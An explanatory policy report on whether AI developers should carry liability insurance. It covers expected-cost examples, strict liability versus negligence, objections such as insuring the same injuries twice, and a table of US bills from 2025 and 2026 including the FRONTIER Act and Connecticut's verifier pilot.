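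Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $2 billion of harm, but victims would have only a 20 per cent chance of proving their case. The insurer would then expect to pay $4 million a year instead of $20 million. A precaution that halved the danger would reduce expected harm by $10 million a year, but it would lower the premium by only $2 million, even if the insurer passed on its whole saving. Under the liability shield in the Illinois General Assembly's bill, even a $2 billion policy could have paid nothing to the victims of a negligent disaster.

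Even without such a shield, developers' liability is uncertain. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but that few precedents show who must pay when an AI agent causes harm or how careful its developer has to be. Insurers will set their prices partly by guessing the answers.

Negligence law could also make a mutual or pool that insured the whole industry less effective at preventing harm. Courts tend to judge a company by its industry's usual practice, so an insurer with a monopoly can limit its payments by keeping that standard low. Trout expects such an insurer to help careless developers reach the standard but to have less interest in research that would raise it. Under strict liability, the insurer would gain from any research that prevented harm.

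Trout cites workers' compensation as evidence that clear liability helps. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and Trout reports that injury rates fell by 50 per cent between 1926 and 1945, as insurers' inspectors and engineers worked on safety. Machinery and types of work also changed in that period, so the figure does not show how much of the fall was due to insurers.

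### Objections to compulsory insurance

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that supporters of strict liability often overlook the cost of insuring the same injuries twice. Many victims already have their own insurance. If an AI system injures people whose health insurers pay their medical bills, strict liability would often make the developer's insurer pay for the same injuries. The public would then pay for both kinds of insurance through health premiums and higher AI prices. Geistfeld, the Reporter (main drafter) for an American Law Institute project on civil liability for AI, concludes that strict liability could leave people worse off even if it made AI safer.

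Whether strict liability is worth its cost depends partly on the price of liability cover. Suppose strict liability halved a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $2 billion accident, preventing an average of $10 million of harm a year, and victims had already insured half of the loss. The developer's insurer would expect to pay $5 million a year for losses that were insured twice. If premiums were double the expected claims, covering those losses would cost $10 million a year. Victims would get half of that back as a second payment, leaving a net cost of $5 million, which is less than the harm prevented. But if premiums were 6 per cent of the limit, the same $1 billion of cover would cost $60 million a year, far more than the benefit. A mutual could reduce the cost by returning premiums it did not need.

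Geistfeld's objection is weaker where victims have no insurance of their own, as with many losses from natural disasters. A law could also reduce the duplication by letting a victim's insurer recover its payment from the developer's insurer. The developer would still be charged for the full harm, but the two insurers would spend more on lawyers.

Another worry is that insurers would lobby to limit developers' liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that courts in many places award more when a defendant is insured. Trout also cites a study of the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little sign that insurers had much influence. This evidence may not apply to an AI mutual, because its owners would be the leading developers, who would have their own reasons to lobby for less liability and plenty of money to do so.

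Private oversight might also displace public regulation and leave the government with too little expertise. Trout takes this concern seriously but notes that the two can support each other. Car insurers, for instance, promoted the airbag and then lobbied for a law requiring it. The threat of regulation can also make private oversight stricter. Trout and colleagues suggest that, as part of a backstop, governments could share summary results from classified tests of AI models with insurers, which no private evaluator could produce. That would work only if the government kept enough experts to run the tests.

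The most immediate danger of a compulsory scheme is that lack of cover would halt development. Trout calls stopping all development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory". Weil is not worried if a developer has to slow down or change direction because it cannot afford its premium, since the premium would be steering it away from activities that harm society. Weil also expects insurers to charge more for systems they find hard to evaluate, which would reward openness.

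A high price for cover can be useful when it reflects a high risk. But if insurers refuse to sell a $2 billion policy at any price, careful developers have to stop along with careless ones, and neither can get cover by becoming safer. A government could avoid this by starting with a limit that insurers will sell, perhaps $300 million, and raising it once a mutual or pool was ready. Less compensation would be available to victims in the meantime.

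### Bills in 2025 and 2026

A search of American bills from 2025 and 2026 found none that would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so there is no proposed amount to compare with Trout's $2 billion. The search was not exhaustive and could have missed a state bill. Lawmakers have been more interested in verifiers, as the measures Weil describes show.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
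|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Makes the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, which report to federal overseers | Introduced in July 2026 with support from both parties |
| SB 813 (California) | Protects developers from some lawsuits if they meet a licensed private body's standards | Failed |
| Connecticut's AI law | Lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a pilot; certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it | Enacted in spring 2026 |
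| Virginia's study | Has a state commission study verifiers | Under way |

Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) identifies the Virginia measure as HB 797 and SB 384. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), verifiers would assess a developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring. Weil thinks Congress could add compulsory insurance by amending this bill, which already provides for licensing and federal oversight. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

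Other proposals would change liability itself. The *AI LEAD Act*, as summarized by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when one causes harm. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Either bill could give insurers more liability to price.

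The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes. Its definition of a catastrophe includes 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. The bill sets no cap on damages and does not require insurance, so a start-up that caused a $10 billion accident could be liable for the full amount but able to pay almost none of it.

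The model bill might even prevent developers from insuring. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier AI developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a developer for these catastrophes. This is meant to stop developers from passing liability to their customers, but liability insurers make the same promise. A court might decide that the drafters did not mean to include insurance, but a state that wanted developers to be able to pay their victims would do better to add an exception for insurance policies.
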